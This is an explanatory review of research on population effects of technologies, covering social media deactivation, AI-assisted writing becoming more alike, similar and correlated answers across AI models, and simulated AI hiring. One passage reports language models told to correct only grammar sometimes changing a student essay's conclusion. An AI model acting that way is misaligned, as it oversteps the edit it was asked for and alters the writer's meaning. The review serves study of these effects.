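The effect of everyone leaving social media could plausibly be larger or smaller than the effect of one person leaving alone. If everyone left, friends would organise their parties some other way and nobody would miss out, which would make the population effect larger. But a person who leaves alone can still hear about a missing child or a local support group from relatives who stayed. If the relatives leave too, that help is gone unless something replaces it, which would make the population effect smaller.

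For news knowledge, even the direction of the aggregate effect is uncertain. People who left Facebook while others stayed knew less about recent events. If everyone left, newspapers might lose the readers that Facebook sends them and cut back on reporting, which would leave people even less informed. Or people might go back to visiting news sites directly and end up knowing more than they do now.

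Elections raise the same difficulty. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump in the 2020 US election, by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, though the result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. The candidates spent an estimated $1.6 billion on digital advertising in that election. Without Facebook, they would have spent much of Facebook's share of that money elsewhere, and the effect on the vote might have been quite different from the experiment's estimate.

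Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would reduce polarization more than their experiment did. Less polarized people tend to share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. Their extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These are good reasons, but writers might instead learn which phrases rank highly and use them in posts that are just as divisive. Writers have no reason to make either change during an experiment in which only a few readers see the new ranking.

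Recent age bans and Facebook's gradual spread across US colleges affected whole groups at once, so they come closer to showing the population effect than individual deactivations do, although neither was randomly assigned. Researchers can also ask people what a collective change would be worth to them.

### What users would pay for everyone to leave

Economists usually measure the value of a free product by asking how much users would need to be paid to give it up. If someone wants $50 to leave TikTok for a month, they value TikTok at $50 a month for that person. This assumes that leaving TikTok puts a person in the same position as if it had never existed. But anyone who leaves while their friends stay may miss the jokes, plans and gossip shared on the app. Part of the $50 is then compensation for being left out, a problem TikTok created. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this with luxury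 brands, which some people may buy mainly to avoid the low status of not owning them.

To separate out that compensation, they asked students about deactivating together as well as alone. For the collective deactivation, a student could either ask for money or offer to pay for it to happen.

Such questions can have real consequences. In the survey for *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), people said yes or no to each of several cash offers for leaving Instagram for a month. The researchers would pick one respondent in 100, choose one of the offers at random and honour that person's answer. Respondents gain nothing by exaggerating. If someone would leave for $50 but holds out for $80, and the random offer is $60, they miss a deal that would have left them $10 better off.

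The TikTok figures given earlier ($55 and $24) are slightly lower than those in the 2023 draft of the study, which had these averages for both platforms:

| | Payment wanted to leave alone | Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 | $87 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 | $57 |

The last column is the difference between the population effect and the individual effect, in dollars. For TikTok, the average user is $59 worse off if only they leave and $28 better off if everyone leaves. So for someone who is already off TikTok, the departure of the other students is worth $87. The deactivation experiments could not measure this difference because the other users stayed on the platform.

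Each student has a good reason to stay on the platform as long as the others do, even though the average student would be better off if they all left. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. In a draft of their paper, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence. An analyst who looked only at how many people use TikTok, or at how much they would have to be paid to give it up, would conclude that it made them better off.

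The most obvious objection is that people may not mean what they say about a world without TikTok. Students had real money at stake, but they may have doubted that the researchers would ever shut down accounts across a campus, and so offered money they didn't expect to pay. Some may have wanted to express disapproval of social media. Others may have thought that TikTok was bad for their friends, in which case the $28 partly reflects a wish to help them rather than any benefit to the students themselves. Students put a positive value on map apps, which suggests that they weren't hostile to technology in general, but they may still have disliked social media in particular.

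If students overstated what they would pay for a collective departure from Instagram by $10, the true average would be zero and there would be no trap. For TikTok, the overstatement would have to be $28. But it would have to be $57 for Instagram and $87 for TikTok for the individual and collective valuations to agree. The evidence that other people's use changes the value of a platform is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the average student would be better off without it.

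Students are also unusual in that they live close together, share many friends and hear about most events through the same few apps. Being the only one to leave is therefore probably worse for them than for a 50-year-old. An older user who runs a shop through Instagram might pay to keep the app. Recruiting only people willing to join a deactivation study probably left out many of those most attached to the apps and made the collective valuation look more negative. The study measured only users' own valuations, so it left out the income that creators and advertisers would lose.

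People may also misjudge how they would feel after leaving. In the 2020 experiment, people wanted money to leave Facebook but reported feeling slightly better once they had. Both can be true, since a person can be in a better mood and still miss useful information. But after the payments ended, the people who had left for six weeks used Facebook 23% less than the control group, and Instagram 15% less. If students similarly overestimate how much they would miss TikTok, they ask for too much money to leave on their own and offer too little to have everyone leave, themselves included. Both errors would make the trap look smaller than it is.

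The collective question also covered only four weeks and the participating students at one university, which is narrower than a wish that TikTok did not exist. Friends elsewhere would still have been posting, and the students could have moved to Instagram or YouTube. Some people might welcome a month's break but hate a permanent ban, while others might value a lasting change more because they find a month too short for their friends to form new habits. Researchers could test the students' predictions by switching off TikTok at randomly chosen universities and comparing students' well-being there with that of students elsewhere.

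## Experiments on whether AI assistance makes people's work more alike

Researchers can easily give a whole group of writers the same AI tool, whereas they can rarely change social media for a whole campus. In a typical experiment, they randomly assign people to write with or without AI and have each piece rated for quality. They then measure how similar the pieces within each group are, which ratings of individual pieces can't show.

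Researchers usually measure similarity by running each text through an embedding model, which converts it into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. A group's score is the average over all pairs of texts, or the average similarity between each text and the rest of the group combined. Different embedding models give very different scores, so scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

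Suppose four people write stories set at sea. Working alone, they choose a shipwreck, a mutiny, a whale and a stowaway, and readers give the stories 4, 5, 5 and 6 out of 9. Then a chatbot suggests the same treasure-map plot to all four. Three use it and score 6, 6 and 7. The fourth keeps the stowaway, takes the chatbot's advice on the ending and also scores 7. Every writer's score has risen, but three of the six pairs of stories now share a plot, when none did before.

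### Story ideas from a chatbot

Much of the later work responds to Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group had no AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five.

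Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had used AI. They rated stories by writers offered one AI idea 5.4% more novel than stories written without AI, and stories by writers offered five ideas 8.1% more novel. Writers who had done badly on a separate creativity test gained the most.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average story's similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with five. Doshi and Hauser reported these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores in the group without AI, which was 8.1 points. Wan and Kalman (2025) say in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* that the similarity scores themselves rose by 10.7% and 8.9%, which makes the effect sound much larger than it was.

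The stories could be rated as more novel even though they were more alike, because each rater read only six of them, two on each topic, and so had little chance of noticing that a plot was common. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use AI even if the range of stories narrows when everyone does.

The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found the same pattern across 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Work done with AI was 0.27 SD more creative than work done without it, but the ideas were 0.86 SD less diverse. The two figures measure different things, so the loss isn't necessarily three times as important as the gain.

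### Ideas or polish

AI can supply an idea or help someone express their own. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested these uses separately. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, each with a short explanation. One group worked alone. Another received five suggested metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then received five suggested explanations.

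The table shows how much more alike the work of native speakers was in each AI group than in the group that worked alone.

| Increase in similarity | AI suggested metaphors | AI suggested only explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors alone | +0.036 | +0.007* |
| Metaphors with explanations | +0.028 | +0.046 |

The asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people came up with their own metaphors, their ideas stayed varied, but the AI's explanations made the writing more similar in style. An evaluator who measured only the metaphors would have concluded that this kind of help was harmless.

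Without AI, non-native speakers produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers (0.398 against 0.421, where lower means more varied). When AI suggested the metaphors, the scores were 0.451 and 0.457, and the difference was no longer detectable. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas hid this advantage. They may be right, but their direct test of whether the gap narrowed was not significant (p = 0.28).

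A separate group of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing who had used AI. AI-suggested metaphors scored three to four points higher out of 100 for aptness and explanation, for both native and non-native speakers. Ratings for novelty and surprise rose by almost five points for native speakers but didn't detectably change for non-native speakers. Writers therefore benefited more from the kind of help that narrowed the pool of ideas.

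In these experiments, people could choose among the AI's suggestions but couldn't converse with it. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people use a chatbot however they liked. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Most of those with AI asked for at least one complete draft. These first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts people submitted, so editing and further requests restored much of the variety. The submitted texts were still more alike than those written without AI in 19 of 28 statistical tests.

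Jo and Raghavan also paid half the participants bonuses for originality and the other half for technical quality. Among people who used AI to write camera pitches, those paid for originality produced more varied work on six of seven embedding measures, though of modestly lower quality. They copied less from the chatbot, but their pitches were still less varied than those of people who wrote without AI. The effect on stories was too small to detect with 200 people. Someone applying to college has a much stronger reason to stand out than someone competing for a small bonus, so these experiments may overstate how alike real applications would become. For most emails and reports, though, people get no reward for originality.

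### Essays that don't take a side

AI can also change the opinions that people's writing expresses. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them access to a chatbot, which 27 used heavily. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

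However, people decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them. Random assignment allows a partial check, because the group without AI should contain the same mix of people. If the undecided had all become heavy users, the light users should have been less neutral than the group without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues found that light users' essays broadly resembled those written without AI. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because there were only 28 light users. Comparing everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who wasn't would avoid the problem. If light use had no effect on neutrality, the increase across all 55 people would be about 34%.

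A neutral essay also doesn't show that its writer has become neutral. Some people may have submitted a balanced essay while still firmly believing that money makes people happy. But anyone reading many such essays would see a narrower range of opinions than the writers actually hold.

Abdulhai and colleagues then studied editing, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after receiving expert feedback, and the researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to models from three companies. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in different directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion. One edit changed a student's statement that America was perhaps not ready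 for self-driving cars to a statement that it was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The writers could not reject any of the models' edits, and essays they had approved might have changed less.

### When AI adds variety

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe, and collected 3,414 ideas. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas. In the group without AI, the examples were the six most recent ideas in a chain, so each person's answer became an example for the next, and each chain ended after 20 people. In the other groups, ChatGPT had written a few or many of the examples, and the researchers labelled its ideas as AI-generated in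 some groups but not in others.

Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied but had no detectable effect on how creative the individual ideas were, as scored by a model trained on human ratings. The effect on variety was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that one group's values are always higher. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, by contrast, individual work improved and variety fell.

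Without AI, people's ideas grew more alike as they saw one another's answers. The average distance between ideas fell by about 0.39 points per turn on a 100-point scale, or more than seven points over a full chain. With many AI examples, variety held steady or rose slightly, probably because ChatGPT produced its examples without access to the earlier answers and so kept adding ideas from outside the chain. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect.

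Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, also passed work from one participant to the next. Over 25 rounds, 879 people and many copies of GPT-4o chose and rewrote stories from their neighbours in a network, all beginning with a man who has lost his key. Networks made up only of AI began with the most variety but lost some of it as their stories drifted towards themes such as space. Networks that were half human and half AI gained variety and ended with the most. People tended to keep the man and his key, while the AI tended to invent something new. But the measure of variety included the AI's own stories, so the result doesn't show that people's stories became more varied. Readers rated the mixed networks' stories well below those written by AI alone.

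### Why the results differ

The groups working without AI were treated differently in these experiments. Doshi and Hauser's writers received no suggestions, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw six human ideas. People may also converge when they all follow the same human advice. Wan and Kalman give the example of interior designers who learn to put a mirror opposite a window, which makes each room brighter and all the rooms more alike. Doshi and Hauser's experiment can't show whether an AI idea makes people's writing more alike than a popular human idea would. Researchers could test this by adding a group that receives ideas written by people.

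Homogenization also seems to depend partly on how a company sets up its product. Doshi and Hauser's software sent GPT-4 the same short request for every writer on a topic. Wan and Kalman repeated one of these requests 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had an AI write plots in the style of ten invented personas with different backgrounds and tastes, and the average similarity between plots from different personas was 83. Stories that people wrote using these plots were as varied as those written without AI. Wan and Kalman used a newer model for the personas than for the repeated request, so the personas may not explain the whole difference between the plots.

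Using several assistants might help too, but the evidence is thin. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analyzed essays by 247 people who wrote with no AI, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. When people had both, each assistant had a different role, such as raising counterarguments or checking evidence. The similarity of the ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two, but the difference between one assistant and two could have been due to chance (p = 0.065). Quality ratings rose in both AI groups. The one-assistant group also included both Claude and ChatGPT users, so the separate roles may have mattered more than the number of companies. The benefit of a second model also depends on how similar the models' own answers are.

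Then there is the question of how many people use AI. Most of these experiments compare a group in which everyone has access with one in which nobody does. In a large population where a share p of people use AI, the average similarity between two texts is

p² × A + 2p(1 − p) × M + (1 − p)² × H.

Here A is the similarity between two texts written with AI, H is the similarity between two written without it, and M is the similarity between one of each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A is 0.46, H is 0.40 and M is 0.35. If nobody uses AI, the average similarity is 0.40. If half of people do, it falls to about 0.39, which means slightly more variety. If everyone does, it rises to 0.46. An evaluator who measured variety at half adoption would therefore find no loss, even though full adoption would cause one. Jo and Raghavan found that heavily AI-written texts formed a cluster separate from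 human ones, as did Abdulhai and colleagues, and this separation would make M low.

Researchers also disagree about which similarities to count. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, points out that texts can use a wide vocabulary and still say much the same thing. In Jo and Raghavan's story trial, editing removed nearly all of AI's effect on shared wording, but the stories were still more alike on the embedding measures. Shiiku and colleagues measured diversity by word overlap, so they could have missed stories that had the same plot in different words.

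Stories' similarity scores aren't independent, because one unusual story changes the score of every other story in its group. Jo and Raghavan allowed for this by recalculating the results with each writer left out in turn. Doshi and Hauser used ordinary regression on the scores, which may have made their similarity result look more certain than it was.

Nearly all these studies involve short tasks that people finish in one sitting. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most of them also keep a person in charge of the writing, while in newer arrangements AI does most of the work and people contribute at particular stages. Such arrangements could affect variety quite differently.

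### When it is good to be alike

Some convergence is an improvement, as when more people reach the same answers because more of them are correct. This happened in a separate experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which people practised maths problems and then solved similar ones without help. People who had practised without AI got about 42% of the answers right, compared with about 65% for those who had practised with an AI tutor and AI classmates that made mistakes.

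Summaries are a less obvious case. Wan and Kalman cite a study by Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) in which people summarized scientific abstracts. Summaries written with AI scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, against 27.1% for those written without it, and kept more of the original keywords (40.1% against 31.2%). If those keywords were important, some of the extra similarity came from better summaries. Similarly, Jo and Raghavan's camera pitches had to describe the same product, and errors about its zoom would have made them more varied but no better.

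Variety matters more when a group needs one excellent idea. Suppose ten people each independently have a 10% chance of thinking of one. The group's chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose AI doubles each person's chance to 20% but gives all ten the same idea. The group's chance falls to 20%, even though every member is better off. If the ten people instead had five independent ideas, each with a 20% chance of being excellent, the group's chance would be about 67%, slightly better than without AI. So a group can lose some variety and still do better if the remaining ideas are good enough. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) similarly argues that groups should aim for enough variety to keep exploring, since too much makes it harder to work together.

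Evaluators can't tell from a similarity score whether people have converged on a correct fact or on the same mistake. The score may also combine trivial changes with important ones. For example, AI could make essays about money and happiness more alike by correcting their spelling, which loses nothing of value, and by removing the writers' opinions, which are what readers wanted from the essays. Evaluators therefore need to measure accuracy, style and opinions separately, and decide before the experiment which of them ought to vary.

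## Tests of whether different AI models give the same answers

Switching from one chatbot to a rival adds variety only if the rival gives different ideas. Suppose a hundred students ask for an essay topic, with twenty using each of five chatbots. If all five usually suggest the same topic, the essays will be almost as alike as if every student had used the same chatbot. Similarly, if all five misread a job applicant's CV in the same way, applying to employers that use different chatbots would do little to help the applicant.

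Researchers test whether different AI models give the same answers by sending identical questions to many models and comparing the responses. This is far cheaper than an experiment with people, and a single study can cover hundreds of models.

### The Artificial Hivemind

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 questions that people had asked chatbots and that have no single right answer. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these questions and studied 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, with settings that let its answers vary. The researchers then used an embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between answers, as in many of the writing experiments.

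When one model gave several answers to the same question, their average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word.

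Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each question and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight different models. If every model had its own distinctive style of answer, they would all have come from one.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the answers, Jiang and colleagues saw two groups, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

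### How alike is alike?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed both the map and the baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected new answers from 15 models and reanalyzed 43 models' answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

A two-dimensional map kept only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers in the new data, so Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read each answer and record what the answer compared time to.

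| Time compared to | New answers, 15 models | Original answers, 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers offered several metaphors, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. The answers contained one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. This corrects the description, but it's hardly evidence of variety when nine in ten of the original answers mention a river. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but point out that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that people have compared time to a river since antiquity. A group of human writers might do so nearly as often.

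Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is to the baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas have nothing in common, so they will always look more alike than answers to unrelated questions. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs by having a language model label the ideas and, separately, by grouping the answers' embeddings.

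| | Ideas labelled by a language model | Answers grouped by embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Median similarity of different-idea pairs | 0.703 | 0.723 |
| Share of these pairs above 0.8 | 20% | 32% |
| How many times as often the original same-question pairs exceed 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't establish that two answers share an idea. The original pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the baseline pairs, but this gap is hard to interpret. The baseline excludes every pair with a shared idea, so any group that gives some matching answers will exceed it, including a group of people. The original figure (61.2% of pairs above 0.8) also comes from a test of how much each model repeats itself, so the gap doesn't directly measure agreement between rival models. The lowest average similarity between rival models, 0.71, is about what different ideas would produce.

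The count of eight models had no baseline. If the 25 models were completely interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of them, so eight is well short of interchangeability. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

The two groups also disagreed about remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried a setting called min-p, which changes how a model picks its next word and is supposed to increase variety. The answers stayed similar, so Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence against other remedies. They tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

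All five of Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings raised most embedding measures of variety. Under the strongest two, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. However, the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to at least 39%, and the number of distinct ideas did not detectably increase. Rewording also increased variety within each model's answers more than it increased differences between models. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether rewording made the answers worse. They say the published evidence doesn't establish that the Artificial Hivemind is real, but that they haven't settled whether it is.

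Both sides relied on embedding scores, which match readers' judgments only loosely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers, mostly taken unchanged from the Artificial Hivemind data. The ratings of shared meaning correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and at 0.61 with a method that matches answers sentence by sentence. One pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 got 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

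Whether different models appear to be converging also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that each model's own answers had become more alike. But different models had moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Judged by embedding similarity alone, they seemed to be converging.

### Comparisons with people

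In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave chatbots and people standard creativity tests, such as thinking of new uses for everyday objects. The sample was 22 chatbots and 102 people, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Individual chatbots did as well as the average person or slightly better on most tests, but the chatbots' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were.

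In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used the same embedding model as the original study and added the comparison with human answers that it lacked. They gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 models and compared the models' answers with ones that volunteers had written for a public data set. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Switching models therefore closed about half of the gap in variety between a single model and people.

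The human figure also supports Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, since the similarity between two people's answers to the same question is far closer to the models' 0.750 than to the 0.11 typical of unrelated answers. The models' answers were still more alike than people's by 0.093 overall, and were more alike in every language except Basque, where people's answers were more alike. But each prompt had only about three human answers, and the models wrote about four times as much as the people. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and people. Davey and colleagues didn't report that check for answers from different models, so length or a shared chatbot style could account for some of the 0.093.

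Comparing arguments directly avoids the problem of interpreting embedding scores. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions by models from five companies. They used another model to identify each essay's main argument and judge which arguments overlapped. Among human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility, while only two of the nine human writers argued this.

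The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The newspaper invited its contributors and may have chosen them because they disagreed. The researchers also reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which hides any rarer arguments the model sometimes made. When they asked for varied essays instead, a typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments, while all five together covered 74%. Using several models helped, but mostly with common arguments. Together the models covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made.

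Models can also agree on a different answer from the one most people give. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people to estimate reasonable amounts in 25 legal situations. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. Most models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home. The models' answers varied more than people's on how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, but the models' median was 90 days, compared with 10 days for people.

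### Shared mistakes

Questions with known answers let researchers separate shared errors from agreement on the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In the second, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

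Random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If people who don't know the capital of Australia chose Sydney 90% of the time, and Melbourne and Perth 5% each, two of them would agree 81.5% of the time (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²) without influencing each other. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also rejects the one-third baseline, because models favour certain answer positions.

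*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead uses other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. This is an improvement, but like Jo and colleagues' correction for hard questions, it can hide real similarity between models.

Differences between pairs of models are more informative, because every pair answered the same questions. Two models from the same company agreed on mistakes more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in one data set and 7 in the other. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The best models may be becoming more alike, or they may share mistakes because they fail mostly on hard questions, which may have the most plausible wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same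 answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An auditor who relied on vendors' names would have counted these as two independent systems.

Shared mistakes make a second opinion less useful. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. Errors by the most capable models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Google's own models (0.40). By the earlier formula for independent decision-makers, six graders with that correlation provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. The correlation between a top model and an openly downloadable one was only 0.07, though the open models were less accurate.

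*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from earlier research. A surprising event also makes every forecaster err in the same direction, so the choice of questions can raise the correlation.

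A majority vote among models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the panel may explain some of the shortfall. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though a model in the panel had the right answer.

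### Simulated hiring

Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In their first simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the firms used a mix of models, about 20% got none.

This is far below the 75% of applicants who would get no interviews if every firm used the same ranking. But 75% would also get none if every firm ranked applicants perfectly, because all the firms would interview the same people. The exclusion rate alone therefore can't distinguish firms that make the same mistakes from firms that all judge applicants well.

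A second simulation limited each of 30 firms to one hire and let applicants choose between offers. The results matched Peng and Garg's theory. With one shared model, the strongest applicants were less likely to find a job, but those who were hired got jobs they ranked higher. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. Firms made the best hires when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models shared more errors than a random mix, but their accuracy more than made up for it.

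In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) examined which job candidates AI models exclude. They tested ten models from different developers, each in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained version, which has also been taught to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The models chose between two invented candidates. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, and kept everything else the same. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time.

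The share of candidates excluded was 5.6% with the base versions of the models and 17.3% after post-training. It would have been about 1% if each decision had been a coin toss, and about 50% if all ten models had always agreed. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase after post-training to closer agreement about qualifications, which employers would presumably welcome.

Age was the main source of inequality. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Every post-trained model disadvantaged older candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

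Whether post-training made exclusion more unequal depends on the measure. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% afterwards. The gap between the highest and lowest groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The candidates were short synthetic profiles, and all ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the rates may not apply to the software that employers buy.

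### From answers to people

These tests usually give every model equal weight, but some products have far more users than others. If C is the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same model, the average similarity between their answers is

C × W + (1 − C) × B,

where W is the similarity within a model and B is the similarity between models. With Davey and colleagues' figures (W = 0.857 and B = 0.750), four equally popular models would give 0.777. If one model had 70% of users and three others had 10% each, the average would be 0.806. Even with countless small competitors, it would not fall below 0.750, so breaking up a dominant product would restore only part of the variety found among people.

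This calculation assumes that everyone types the same request, but users mention their own circumstances, ask follow-up questions and reject suggestions they dislike. A test with fixed prompts therefore probably overstates the similarity of the answers people receive. The hiring simulations have a similar limitation, because real firms advertise different jobs and write their own instructions for the software, and a recruiter may overrule its ranking.

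People also don't simply adopt what a chatbot gives them. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, the texts people submitted were more varied than the chatbot's first drafts. When people do follow the same advice, the result isn't always harmful. If every landlord and tenant hears that 24 hours is reasonable notice, they may have fewer disputes, or tenants who used to get two days' notice may now get one. To find out which happens, researchers would have to study landlords and tenants as well as chatbots.

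## Population data over time, from social media rollouts to published text

When a technology spreads through a college, a country or a profession, it affects both the people who use it and those who don't. Surveys and archives that cover the years before and after can therefore capture effects between people, which researchers miss when they pay scattered volunteers to stop using it. But other things change over the same years, and the technology doesn't spread at random.

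### When Facebook reached a college

Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a participating college to join, so on any given date some campuses had Facebook and others did not. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with a national survey of student health that had more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008.

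Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose severe depression rises from 30% to 34% of students at a college that gets Facebook, and from 20% to 22% at one that doesn't. The colleges started at different rates, and depression rose even without Facebook. Subtracting the second increase from the first accounts for both and leaves 2 percentage points, the estimated effect of Facebook. The estimate is right only if depression would have changed by the same amount at both colleges without Facebook, an assumption called parallel trends.

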